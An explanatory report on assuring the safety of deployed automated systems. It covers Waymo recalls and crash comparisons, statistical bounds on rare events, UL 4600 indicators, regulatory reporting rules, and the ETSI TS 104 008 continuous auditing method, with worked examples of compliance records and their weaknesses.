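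Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, after a collision. A car had followed a police officer's hand signals at an intersection, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

Restricting where a car may drive is often quicker than correcting its software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo's finding that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps while engineers worked on a permanent correction. Such limits protect people only if Waymo can tell in advance where the dangerous conditions will be. For example, it can apply a ban on all freeways more reliably than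 a ban on freeways with unannounced roadworks.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

In September 2026 Waymo published a comparison covering 271 million driverless miles up to the end of June. Waymo reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles. Waymo also reports 95% fewer serious crashes.

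Waymo's own researchers compare its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. The data on Waymo's cars come largely from crash reports that the company must send to NHTSA. For human drivers, Waymo's published method uses police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the places where it operates. The researchers restrict the human data to similar vehicles and roads, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raise the human crash figure to account for crashes that people don't report to the police.

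NHTSA has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If the September figure includes a correction of that size for underreporting, removing it would lower the reduction from 82% to about 73%. Waymo's crash rate would still be well below that of human drivers, and removing the correction entirely would be unfair to Waymo, which has to report even minor crashes.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The analysis also found fewer crashes for Waymo, with 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. This 68% difference is not directly comparable with the 82% figure, because the two cover different distances and may count different types of crash.

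Critics have questioned the data more than the finding that Waymos crash less often than human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the favourable average. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober driver in a new car.

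### One total, many versions

Even a perfect comparison between Waymo and human drivers would cover all the software Waymo has used over several years. Passengers today ride with the newest release, which may have driven only a small share of the total miles.

Suppose a fleet with Waymo's record drives 4 million miles a week and gets a new release every five weeks, so each release covers 20 million miles. At the past rate, a release would have about 14 injury crashes. If a faulty release doubled that rate, it would have about 27. Adding those crashes and miles to the earlier total would reduce the fleet's advantage over human drivers only from 82% to 81%, so anyone watching the total would probably not notice the problem.

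Counting crashes separately for each release would reveal the doubling, since a release expected to have 14 crashes would rarely have 27 by chance. The count would miss a smaller decline. If the new release were 25% worse, the expected number of crashes would be 17, but a release no worse than its predecessors would have 17 or more crashes more than a fifth of the time. Even the doubling would become clear only after several weeks, when the next release was nearly due.

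### How many miles without a death?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a fleet may have none to count. No deaths in N miles does not mean that the risk is zero. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of seeing none is:

P(no deaths in N miles) = e^(−rN)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that happens when rN is about 3, which gives the "rule of three":

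upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ N

A fleet must drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below one per 100 million miles. That rate is only slightly better than the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A single death would raise the required distance to about 474 million miles.

The rule does not apply directly to Waymo's 271 million miles, because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. An analyst could leave out such a crash, but that requires a judgement about fault, and the analyst would have to judge crashes in the human benchmark the same way.

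The bound is almost useless for a single release. After 20 million miles without a death, the upper bound is 15 deaths per 100 million miles, more than ten times the human rate. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would need 75 weeks to reach 300 million miles, and it would replace its software about 15 times in that time.

The same rule is more useful for checking a correction, provided that N counts relevant encounters instead of miles. If a car wrongly drove past one in every 1,000 stopped school buses before an update, then 1,000 encounters without a mistake would be poor evidence of improvement, because unchanged software would have a 37% chance of the same result. Over 3,000 encounters, that chance falls to 5%. Freeway closures are probably harder to check this way, because cars meet fewer of them and their layouts vary.

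### When earlier miles still count

Discarding all earlier miles after every update would be too strict, because a new release usually keeps most of the previous code, and an update to the passenger's screen should not affect braking. An analyst can instead set N to the new miles plus a fraction of the old ones. The table shows the effect for a fleet that has driven 250 million earlier miles and 20 million on the new release, all without a death.

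| Weight given to earlier miles | Effective miles | Upper bound, deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 270 million | 1.1 |
| 50% | 145 million | 2.1 |
| 10% | 45 million | 6.7 |
| None | 20 million | 15 |

The conclusion depends mostly on the weight, which engineers cannot infer from the absence of deaths. They have to justify it by explaining what changed, which driving decisions the change can affect, and how the old and new versions compare in tests. The cars also need to be driving in similar conditions, because miles on city streets are poor evidence about safety on freeways, however little the software has changed.

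The school-bus fault shows that changing one part of the software can cause a fault in another. An engineer who looked only at the feature for priority vehicles would have found nothing new, because the change was in the prediction software that supplied its information. Any argument for counting miles driven on earlier software as evidence for the new version therefore has to cover everything that uses the changed part's output.

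### Simulation and near misses

Simulation can compare two releases before either has driven many miles. Engineers replay recorded situations with both versions, then vary details such as the speed of another car or the position of a cone. Because both versions face the same situations, differences in traffic or weather cannot explain a difference in the results. A developer can also simulate thousands of school-bus encounters in a day instead of waiting for them to happen on the road.

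Simulation results depend on which situations the engineers include and how realistically the simulated road users behave. If the new software brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the simulator has to estimate how the driver behind would have reacted. Waymo validated its school-bus update before installing it, yet cars with the new software still passed stopped buses. A simulation would miss such failures if it left out the circumstances that caused them.

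Near misses on real roads are another early signal because they are far more common than crashes. One measure is time to collision, the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Developers can count how often this time falls below a chosen limit, and how often the car brakes hard or makes an illegal manoeuvre.

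These counts help only if they track actual danger. A more cautious release might brake hard more often but hit fewer people, so its near-miss count would rise even as its safety improved. Counting rule violations avoids part of this problem, because driving past a stopped school bus is wrong whether or not a child is crossing. But developers can count only the violations they have thought of and can detect. A car that fails to recognise a closed lane may also fail to record that it entered one, so developers also have to rely on road authorities, police or people who review the recordings.

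### Turning a measurement into a reason to re-examine safety

UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, connects such measurements to a safety case, which is an assurance case arguing that the system is safe. The developer has to write the safety case and choose safety performance indicators, each of which pairs a measurement with a threshold. If a measurement breaches its threshold, a claim in the safety case may be false.

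For example, a developer might claim that its cars drive on too early at fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses. If the fleet meets 20,000 stopped buses in a month, it should make no more than about two mistakes. If the claim were true, the probability of eight mistakes would be about 0.1%. The control charts used on X-ray classifiers could also detect a smaller increase that lasted several months.

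After a breach, the engineers have to correct the car's behaviour and find out why the claim failed. The new software may have introduced a fault, the original tests may have left out some situations, or the roads may have changed. The engineers then need to check whether other claims rest on the same mistaken assumption. If the prediction software made wrong predictions about school buses, for instance, claims about ambulances and city buses may need new evidence too. Until the engineers have corrected the argument, the operator should restrict the cars to conditions in which the claims still hold.

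The claim that the correction works then needs its own indicator. Under this approach, the first closed-lane incident after Waymo's June update should have prompted a review of whether the update was adequate, and Waymo would have left the freeways once further incidents passed a threshold set in advance. Waymo's filings on school buses and construction zones mention no such thresholds. UL 4600 leaves the numbers to the developer, so an independent reviewer needs to check that they are strict enough.

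### What companies have to report

US federal crash reporting would have missed most of these problems. NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021 and amended in June 2025, covers crashes in which an automated driving system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies must report the more serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or put them in hospital, within five days. They report lesser crashes monthly if the property damage exceeds $1,000. They don't have to report a car that passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything.

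A separate rule requires a company to report a safety defect within five working days of determining that one exists, so the deadline depends on when the company makes that determination. Waymo decided to correct the school-bus behaviour on 30 October 2025 but did not decide to issue a recall until 2 December. NHTSA can investigate sooner, as it did here, and can order a recall. It does not approve each software release in advance, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration can authorise planned changes to a medical device before the maker carries them out.

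California issues permits to driverless fleets. Its draft rules, described in Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, would require companies to submit safety cases for review. They would also replace annual reports of disengagements, when the automated system stops driving or a human takes over, with reports of failures in the driving system. Companies with deployed fleets would file these every quarter. The updated regulations also let local emergency officials temporarily close an area to driverless vehicles, according to Sierra Daily News.

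UN rules, which many countries outside the US apply, tie reporting more closely to a vehicle's approval. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. It requires the maker to monitor safety-related incidents after sale, report critical ones to the approval authority and have a process for correcting problems. UN Regulation 156 requires makers to assess whether a software update affects an approved system and to record which software each vehicle has. Investigators can use these records to match an incident to a software release.

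Neither regulation was written for a fleet of driverless taxis. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it to a vote that June. The draft requires a safety case, an audited safety management system, and monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in use. UN vehicle regulations take effect at least six months after adoption, so the new rules could not have come into force before the end of 2026, even if the June vote was favourable.

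## ETSI TS 104 008: how continuous auditing works

Under UL 4600, developers of driverless cars connect measurements with claims about safety. ETSI TS 104 008, published in January 2026, describes a similar method for AI systems of any kind, called Continuous Auditing-Based Conformity Assessment (CABCA). An organisation translates the requirements on its system into measurements with pass marks. Software then repeats the measurements, and the results determine whether the system keeps its conformity status. EU law does not require anyone to use the method.

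### A method first tried on cloud services

CABCA comes from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin, which first developed the idea for the security of cloud services. *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) describes a pilot with two services for exchanging sensitive personal data between banks and regulators. Software collected evidence from each service and checked it against selected security requirements. A certification body then issued a certificate based on the results.

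Machine learning systems are harder to audit automatically. Software can check a server's settings to see whether encryption is on, but it cannot tell whether an X-ray classifier was right until somebody supplies the diagnosis. The institute adapted the method to machine learning in IML4E, a European research project that ran from 2021 to 2024 with 12 partners in Germany, Finland and Hungary. During the project, *Continuous Auditing Based Certification for ML-enabled Systems* (Knoblauch and Großmann) proposed the method to ETSI as the basis for new documents. By September 2024, *Final MLOps methodology and the IML4E framework* (Großmann, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2024) had described much of the procedure that ETSI later published.

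Großmann also chairs the AI working group of the ETSI committee that produced the specification, according to ETSI (2026). Fraunhofer sells consulting to organisations that want to introduce the method, according to ITEA's *Continuous certification for MLOps*. The developers therefore have an interest in the method's success, which makes independent trials especially valuable.

### Turning a requirement into a measurement

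The first step, scoping (A0), takes place before any automated assessment. The organisation writes a conformity specification that lists the requirements that apply to its system from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies. If requirements conflict, the law takes precedence over harmonised standards, which take precedence over industry practice and internal policy.

The next step, operationalization (A1), turns the conformity specification into tests that software can run. Suppose a company sells a chest X-ray classifier, and the law requires the product to be suitably accurate. The company would work through five stages:

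1. **Quality dimension:** accuracy.
2. **Risk:** the classifier misses a collapsed lung and delays treatment.
3. **Requirement:** the classifier must flag at least 90% of collapsed lungs, with a check every month.
4. **Metric:** the percentage of confirmed collapsed lungs that the classifier flagged.
5. **Measurement:** software compares the classifier's output with radiologists' reports.

ETSI also requires the company to cover at least unwanted bias, robustness and cybersecurity. The company records all its choices in the operationalization specification, a machine-readable file that configures the assessment software. People read a version generated from the same file, so what they approve should match what the software does. Without a shared file, the two can easily differ when one team writes the policy and another builds the monitoring.

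Most of the judgement in CABCA happens at this stage. Neither collapsed lungs nor the 90% figure comes from the law in the example, and another company could choose a different disease and a lower figure.

### The repeating cycle

Once the file is ready, the assessment can run repeatedly. In evidence gathering (A2), software collects material such as logs, model parameters and data samples, and calculates the metrics. Some metrics come straight from a log, while others require tests. In automated analysis (A3), software compares each result with its threshold. If the classifier flagged 43 of 50 confirmed collapsed lungs, or 86%, the software records a failure against the 90% requirement.

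Reporting (A4) turns these findings into an assessment report and an updated status. The report might include a short summary for managers and a technical annex for engineers and auditors. In follow-up (A5), the company corrects the problem, and the next cycle shows whether the correction worked.

ETSI says that this framework can detect failures to meet requirements "in real time", but it can do so only when the evidence arrives in real time. Software can detect within seconds that a classifier has stopped receiving images, but the confirmed diagnoses needed to check the classifier's accuracy can take weeks. A status updated daily may therefore describe how well the system worked a month ago.

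### How CABCA differs from an ordinary audit

ISO 19011 is the international guideline for auditing management systems. CABCA follows the same basic steps, but the organisation and its software do much of the auditors' work.

| Step | Audit guided by ISO 19011 | CABCA |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Auditors identify them for each audit | The organisation compiles them beforehand and keeps them up to date (A0) |
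| Planning | Auditors set the scope and plan according to risk | The organisation also defines metrics and sets up the software (A1) |
| Evidence | Auditors interview staff, observe work and read documents | Software measures logs, model parameters and data samples (A2) |
| Findings | Auditors judge the evidence | Software compares results with thresholds (A3) |
| Reporting | One formal report at the end | Recurring reports and status updates (A4) |
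| Follow-up | Auditors check the corrections later | The next cycle tests the corrections (A5) |

The main benefit of continuous auditing is finding faults sooner. Ordinary audits typically happen every six to twelve months, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*. If a fault starts at a random time, the next audit would be three to six months away on average. With weekly checks, the average delay would be three and a half days, provided the checks can detect the fault.

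The main thing lost by automating an audit is the auditor's conversations with people. For example, an auditor who interviewed OpenAI's expert testers could have recorded their unease about the sycophantic GPT-4o update. CABCA's software would have missed that unease unless somebody had already made testers' opinions one of the metrics.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach. Outside assessors interview people involved with a system, from the organisation's leaders to those the system affects, and rate both the system and how the organisation built it against a list of good practices. The researchers tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found early evidence that it could identify problems specific to each system. Interviews take too long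 to repeat every week, but an organisation could hold them once a year and use CABCA in between.

CABCA assesses each system separately, although a company can reuse parts of the setup for similar systems. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit assesses the organisation's management rather than the safety or security of a deployed system (*CEDAR-42001*, 2026).

CABCA still depends on good management. Before an organisation starts, ETSI requires it to have:

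- knowledge of the rules that apply and the results of earlier assessments, and AI training for relevant staff
- people who understand the system and can turn requirements into metrics
- equipment for continuous monitoring and analysis
- a process for managing risks and consulting those affected, with a named owner for each system who can commit resources and accept risks.

The automated cycle does not check whether these conditions hold. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit could provide some evidence of whether they do, so an organisation may have good reason to use both.

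### When the software runs a new assessment

Some assessments are planned, such as a monthly review or a check after a system update. Others respond to events, such as significant data drift, falling performance or a security anomaly. The organisation sets how often each requirement is assessed, and the assessment also runs whenever a new model is deployed.

The specification does not require deployment to wait for the result, so a company could follow the procedure while a failing model was already in use. A check that started with the release of the GPT-4o update and took several days would have finished after the update had reached everyone. It would be safer to assess a model before release and block it if it fails.

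Harmful changes can also occur without a new model. The routine traffic change that worsened one of Anthropic's faults, for example, did not alter the model. To catch such faults, an organisation has to define infrastructure changes as triggers or test the live service often enough to notice the effects.

### When people must approve the method again

Before the first cycle, stakeholders review and approve the operationalization specification. These stakeholders might include the provider's managers, customers and an outside auditor. They repeat this approval only after a significant change to the system, its data or the conformity specification. In the meantime, they review the regular assessment reports. A company that retrains its model every week therefore has to assess every version, but it may not need to get the method approved again each time.

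ETSI does not define a "significant" change, so small changes can add up without anyone reviewing the method. Suppose the share of patients over 65 rises by half a percentage point a week. No single week's change looks significant, but after a year the share is 26 points higher. A company can guard against this by comparing the current system and its data with the versions stakeholders last approved, rather than with last week's.

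A change in the data can also make an approved set of metrics incomplete. Kore and colleagues studied an X-ray classifier whose list of findings did not include COVID-19. When the disease arrived, the classifier would still have passed an automated assessment of its average AUC. A drift alarm, followed by a fresh review of the method, would have given people a chance to ask whether the list was still adequate.

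### Who assesses the system

CABCA divides the work among three roles. The auditee, normally the provider, defines the scope, leads the operationalization, runs the measurements and responds to the results. The auditing party judges whether the system conforms. The entity for attestation reports the status to customers, regulators and others. Who fills the last two roles depends on the route.

| Route | Who judges the evidence | Who attests to the result | Outcome |
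|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The provider | The provider | A recorded status |
| Third-party assessment | An independent outside body | Usually the same body | An opinion or report |
| Certification | An accredited certification body | The same body | A certificate, or its withdrawal |

A company can begin with self-assessment and seek a certificate later. The certification body then audits the company's assessment report and the evidence behind it.

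Self-assessment costs the least to set up and offers the least independence, because the same organisation designs the assessment, undergoes it and reports the result. The specification directs auditing parties to remain independent and objective, but a provider assessing itself cannot be independent. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), a paper on the draft EU AI Act that ETSI cites, called for replacing vague concepts with verifiable criteria and for stronger safeguards on internal checks. CABCA addresses the criteria much more than the safeguards.

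Disclosure is another weak point of self-assessment. CABCA requires the attesting entity to communicate the status to "relevant stakeholders", but in a self-assessment the provider is the attesting entity and also decides who is relevant. In a similar approach to certifying cloud services, described in *EMERALD*, the provider must notify the assessment body of any major failure.

### The "living certificate"

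For the certification route, ETSI describes a "living certificate", whose status can change with the evidence, whereas an ordinary certificate stays valid until its expiry date unless somebody intervenes. The provider gives the certification body's software access to a continuous stream of evidence, and the software can renew, update or revoke the certificate automatically. The provider is liable for supplying the evidence and for its integrity, and the certification body for applying the agreed rules correctly and impartially.

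Such a certificate also needs a rule for missing evidence, and the specification gives none. A broken data connection would produce no failed measurements, so badly designed software might leave the certificate in place. Counting completed assessments, as the Mayo Clinic counts algorithm runs each week, would reveal any that were missing.

The developers' 2023 design handled this better because the certification body kept a log of when each assessment was due, so it could notice a late one. It also kept a registry where customers could look up a certificate's scope and current status. The published specification requires neither, so certification bodies would have to add them to their own rules.

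### Issuing, adjusting and revoking the status

If the results meet their thresholds, the system receives a conformity status. If they do not, the responsible party must revoke or adjust it. The specification lists three levels (compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant), and one of its annexed examples adds temporary non-compliance. It does not specify when to adjust a status instead of revoking it, how many failures to allow, or how long a system may remain partially compliant.

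These rules matter because measurements vary by chance. Suppose the X-ray classifier really detects 93% of collapsed lungs, above the required 90%, and a hospital confirms 50 cases a month. In about 13% of months, the classifier will miss six or more of the 50 and fail the test. Over a year, it has an 82% chance of failing at least once, even though it meets the requirement. If its true sensitivity falls to 85%, it will still pass in about 22% of months.

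The company could revoke the status only after two failures in a row. The good classifier has a less than 2% chance of failing both months in any given pair. But the bad classifier then has only a 61% chance of losing its status within two months of the decline, compared with a 78% chance of failing in the first month. A longer series of measurements or a control chart would use the evidence more efficiently. The parties should agree on the rule before the first result arrives, or the provider will be tempted to explain away each failure.

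A failure calls for corrective action, but ETSI TS 104 008 does not require the organisation to stop using the system in the meantime, even if the system's status is revoked. The operationalization specification must include escalation procedures, and a careful company would use them to state which failures mean it must withdraw the system immediately.

### When a supplier provides part of the system

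Many AI systems contain components from several companies. CABCA lets a company include a supplier's assessment in its own, which ETSI calls nesting. As one of its measurements, the company queries the supplier's assessment software, which replies with the component's current status. The supplier can query its own suppliers in the same way.

For example, the travel company described earlier could query the status of the language model behind its assistant. If the provider's latest update failed a security test, the company could find out automatically and switch to another model. It would not have to repeat the provider's tests, for which it probably lacks the access and expertise.

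But the customer still has to test the complete system, because the supplier's status covers only the supplier's own requirements. A model can pass all its provider's tests and still stop recommending non-stop flights first. Small errors also combine. If a system needs four components to work in sequence, and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole system succeeds only about 96% of the time. Every supplier could then meet a 99% requirement while the customer's system missed a 98% one.

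Nesting also requires suppliers to answer the query. Abraham and Bucknall found that some AI providers do not even document version names that customers can pin. Providing a live conformity status would require much more openness, which a small customer can hardly insist on.

### What the trials have tested

Knoblauch and Shrestha's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) reports the main published trial of CABCA on an AI system. The system answers questions about medical images, and they trained it on ROCO, a collection of radiology images. They took the requirements from part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices by an alliance of German notified bodies, the organisations that assess such devices for the EU market. The alliance and Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, later published a joint version, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical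 Devices* (2024).

The trial shows how to turn industry guidance into measurements, but it is only a proof of concept. Its published summary does not list the requirements that Knoblauch and Shrestha automated or report how well the assessment worked. The word "partially" in their description matters because audits are hard to automate mostly where they ask questions that software cannot answer. For example, software can easily check the training data for missing values, but it is much harder to automate a check of whether doctors understand the system's limits.

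A stronger trial would run CABCA on a deployed system for a year or more while independent auditors examined the same system in the usual way. It could show which faults each approach missed, how often CABCA revoked a status without good reason, and what the work cost. Having two teams operationalize the same requirements separately would also help. If the system passed under one team's metrics and failed under the other's, the status would depend more on who wrote the metrics than on the system.

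No independent trial of this kind appears to have been published. Knogin, a software vendor, says that its platform implements the specification "end to end", but this product description is not evidence that the method works. *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026) extends CABCA to general-purpose AI models, the kind used in chatbots, but does not test the method independently.

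### Can a provider set itself an easy test?

The auditee chooses the metrics, proposes the thresholds and supplies the evidence, so it can make passing easier in many ways. For example, if the pass mark had been an AUC of 0.75, Epic's first sepsis model would have passed on Epic's own figures but failed on Michigan's. In a self-assessment, Epic would have chosen both the patients and the definition of sepsis.

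The specification requires the auditee to justify each threshold by the system's intended use and operating setting, and to relate it to the system's legal risk category. The auditee must also identify known sources of uncertainty in its measurements. If an AI model does the measuring, as when one language model grades another, the auditee must assess the measuring model's uncertainty too.

These rules make weak tests easier to spot but do not prevent them. The specification recommends ("should") that the auditee quantify the variation in its measurements, but the auditee may document it in some other way. The specification also does not explain how uncertainty should affect the verdict, so a classifier that scores 91% against a 90% threshold passes even if the margin of error is 8 points.

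Outside approval of the method is the most important safeguard. In a third-party assessment, the auditing party has to "verify or formally accept" the scope and operationalization. Verifying could mean testing whether the metrics track real harm, while accepting could mean little more than signing a document. A customer who relies on the assessment should ask whether the auditor verified the method or only accepted it.

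Most of the evidence comes from the provider's own computers, so the provider could tamper with it and make even a good test useless. Knoblauch and Großmann acknowledged this problem in 2023. They proposed that the auditor inspect the measurement software and calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software or its settings. The software would run in a sealed environment, and each delivery of evidence would carry the auditor's signature. The auditor would have to inspect the software again after any change to it or to the scope.

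The published specification calls for encryption, access controls, version control and integrity checks, but does not require a sealed environment. On the certification route, it makes the provider liable for the integrity of the evidence. Encryption protects records from outsiders, but not from a provider that controls the system producing them. Liability may deter fraud, but only if someone can detect it.

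Even if the software were sealed, its fingerprint would show that the agreed program ran, but not that the provider gave it representative data. A provider could leave difficult cases out of the sample and still send correctly signed results. The auditor would need to choose the sample instead of the provider, or compare the number of cases in the assessment with the number in the provider's business records.

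### When a passing system is still unsafe

*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a set of slides from November 2023 (Knoblauch, 2023), listed three limits of the method: it is not fully automated, turning requirements into measurements can be subjective, and some important aspects of quality cannot be measured. The 2023 paper also acknowledged that automation had simplified some parts of the assessment, and that the method worked poorly for federated learning, in which many organisations or devices train a model without pooling their data.

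TS 104 008 handles unmeasurable requirements awkwardly. A source can enter the conformity specification only if it provides measurable parameters or lets the organisation derive them, yet the specification must also cover the essential legal requirements. For example, a law might require that staff can effectively oversee a system. The organisation could measure how often staff override it, but a low rate could mean that the system is usually right or that nobody is checking. It would be more honest to report such a requirement separately and leave it to a human auditor.

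The assessment also leaves out any risk that the organisation decides to accept instead of reducing. This is reasonable, because no system is free of risk and measuring everything would be impractical. But a reader who sees the status "compliant" needs to know which risks the organisation accepted, and why.

More often, a metric captures only part of what the requirement is meant to protect. Knoblauch and Großmann give the example of a business that needs accurate customer data. They measure accuracy as the share of records that are complete and correctly formatted, with a threshold of 95%. Suppose 300 of 10,000 records have formatting errors and another 2,000 contain old addresses in the correct format. The business scores 97% and passes, although only 77% of its records are accurate. Checking a random sample with customers would reveal the problem, but is slower and harder to automate.

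Shea Brown, who runs the AI audit firm BABL AI, argues in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time* (2026) that continuous assessment cannot replace periodic audits. Brown points out that approving the operationalization specification is itself an assessment at a single moment. The monitoring software then needs checking like any other software, and a second automated monitor would need checking too. At some stage an independent person has to judge whether the metrics and thresholds make sense.

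Brown's firm sells such audits and so benefits from this conclusion, but the specification's text supports the argument. The specification moves much of the human judgement from the system's behaviour to the design of the test, which changes less often. Brown also expects auditors to repeat their review at regular intervals, whereas the specification requires a new approval only after a significant change, so a method with a poor metric could stay in use for years. Organisations can close that gap by setting an expiry date for each approval and by reviewing the method whenever a serious incident occurs while the system's status is still "compliant".

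## What a traceable record contains, from the legal requirement to the log file

Most people who rely on a CABCA status have not run the assessment, so they need a record that shows where the status came from. A traceable record lets a reader follow links from a result to the legal requirement it bears on, and from the requirement to the result. Annex A of ETSI TS 104 008 illustrates such records with two invented systems, one that passes its assessment and one that fails. The examples make the links clear, but they omit details that an auditor would need before accepting either result.

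### From a data protection law to a leak rate

A company called ACME sells an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies for staff. The assistant might copy a customer's name, email address or phone number into a summary or a log, where the wrong person could read it. The table shows ACME's record, from the legal requirement to the result.

| Item | Identifier | Content |
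|---|---|---|
| Conformity specification | CS-PII-01 | Prevent readable personal data in outputs and logs. Sources: Article 15 of the EU AI Act and Article 25 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law |
| Quality dimensions | QD-PII | Privacy and accountability |
| Requirement | R-PII-01 | No readable personal data in answers or logs. Check weekly and at every deployment |
| Metric | M-PII-LEAK-RATE | Share of outputs and log entries with detected personal data. Limit: 0.5% |
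| Measurement | MEAS-PII-SCAN | Scan live logs and sampled outputs for names, email addresses and phone numbers. Keep the evidence for 180 days |
| Report of 1 August 2025 | TicketClassifier v1.4 | Leak rate for July: 0.3%. Result: pass. Status: "conformant". Link to the stored scan results |

An auditor can start from the 0.3%, find the scan that produced it and follow the identifiers up to the GDPR. If ACME's lawyers conclude that Article 25 requires something stricter, they can follow the same identifiers down to every requirement, metric and measurement that needs revising. Each item also lists the department responsible for it, such as compliance for the requirement and quality engineering for the metric.

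Following the links also shows that the requirement allows no readable personal data, while the metric allows it in up to 0.5% of outputs. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because detection tools raise false alarms, and that ACME's engineers documented 0.5% as an acceptable risk. At 100,000 outputs a month, that limit would permit up to 500 outputs containing personal data, so customers may want someone other than the engineers to approve it.

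ETSI also requires the chain to include a documented risk, but the example describes the risk only in its introduction and gives it no identifier. The report calls the product "TicketClassifier", although the assistant writes summaries and replies. That mismatch would lead a real auditor to ask whether ACME had tested the right system.

### Does 0.3% show that the assistant met the limit?

ACME's report does not give the number of items scanned, so readers can't tell how precise the 0.3% rate is. If it means three hits in a random sample of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.87%, and the true rate may exceed the limit. With a sample that size, an assistant with a true rate of 0.8% would still pass about 19% of the time. If it means 30 hits in 10,000, the interval runs from 0.20% to 0.43%, entirely below the limit.

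The scan can also miss leaks and flag harmless text. If t is the true leak rate, the scan will on average report:

reported rate = (share of leaks found × t) + [false-alarm rate × (1 − t)]

If the true rate is 0.5%, exactly at the limit, a detector that finds 60% of leaks and raises no false alarms would report 0.3%. If it also wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean items, a reported 0.3% would correspond to a true rate of only about 0.17%. The reported rate can therefore be too low or too high. With three hits in 1,000 and no false alarms, allowing for missed leaks widens the plausible range for the true rate to 0.1%–1.5%.

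ACME's scan uses an AI model to find names, so ETSI's rules on measurement uncertainty apply to that model too. The example documents neither the sampling error nor the model's mistakes. ACME could test the model by planting invented names and phone numbers in sample outputs and counting how many it finds. Planted data may be easier to detect than what real customers write, so people should also read a random selection of the items the model cleared.

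Reporting one leak rate for outputs and log entries together can hide where the leaks are. Suppose the scan covers 9,000 log entries and 1,000 draft replies, and finds personal data in 30 replies and no log entries. The combined rate is 0.3%, but the rate for replies is 3%. The record also needs to define a leak, because a reply that greets a customer by name contains personal data without disclosing it to anyone else.

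To let an outsider judge the pass, ACME should add:

- the number of items scanned and the number of hits, separately for outputs and logs
- how the software chose the sample
- the detector's version, the share of leaks it finds and its false-alarm rate
- the confidence interval, and a rule for results whose interval crosses the limit
- what ACME did about each confirmed leak, since even a passing month may include a breach of someone's privacy.

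*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding whether an AI system may operate, sets a strict rule for uncertain results. The company sets the limit before the test, and the claim counts as supported only if the upper confidence bound is at or below that limit. With three hits in 1,000, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 0.77%, so ACME's claim would be "unresolved" rather than a pass. At an observed rate of 0.3%, ACME would need a sample of roughly 4,000 to support the claim. If the scan found no hits, about 600 items would be enough, assuming the detector misses nothing.

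### A failed check, a plan and a deadline

In the other example, ACME Retail Analytics forecasts the next week's sales of thousands of products for an online shop. If customers' behaviour changes and the forecasts become inaccurate, the shop may order too much stock or run out. Conformity specification CS-DRIFT-01 cites the AI Act's articles on risk management (Article 9) and accuracy and robustness (Article 15). It requires ACME to detect and address significant drift, with a check every day and at each deployment. The metric is the Population Stability Index (PSI), described in the section on chest X-rays, with a limit of 0.20.

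On 7 August 2025 the software reports a PSI of 0.27. It records a failure and opens a non-conformity, an entry for a requirement that the system does not meet:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | NC-DRIFT-20250807 |
| Finding | PSI above the limit for three consecutive days |
| Corrective plan | Retrain on recent data and update how the system rescales its inputs |
| Deadline | 15 August 2025 |
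| Status | Non-conformant (temporary) |

The entry gives an auditor something definite to check on 15 August. But it leaves out who is responsible for the work and whether the shop should keep using the forecasts for the next eight days.

It also lacks a test for closing the non-conformity. Repeating the PSI check would be a poor test because PSI compares live data with the training data. Once ACME retrains on recent data, that data becomes the new baseline, so the PSI will probably fall close to zero whether or not the forecasts improve.

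ACME could easily collect better evidence, because it can compare each forecast with actual sales within about a week. It lists accuracy as a quality dimension but has no metric for it. Forecast error would be a suitable metric, provided that ACME allowed for products that sold out, whose sales understate demand.

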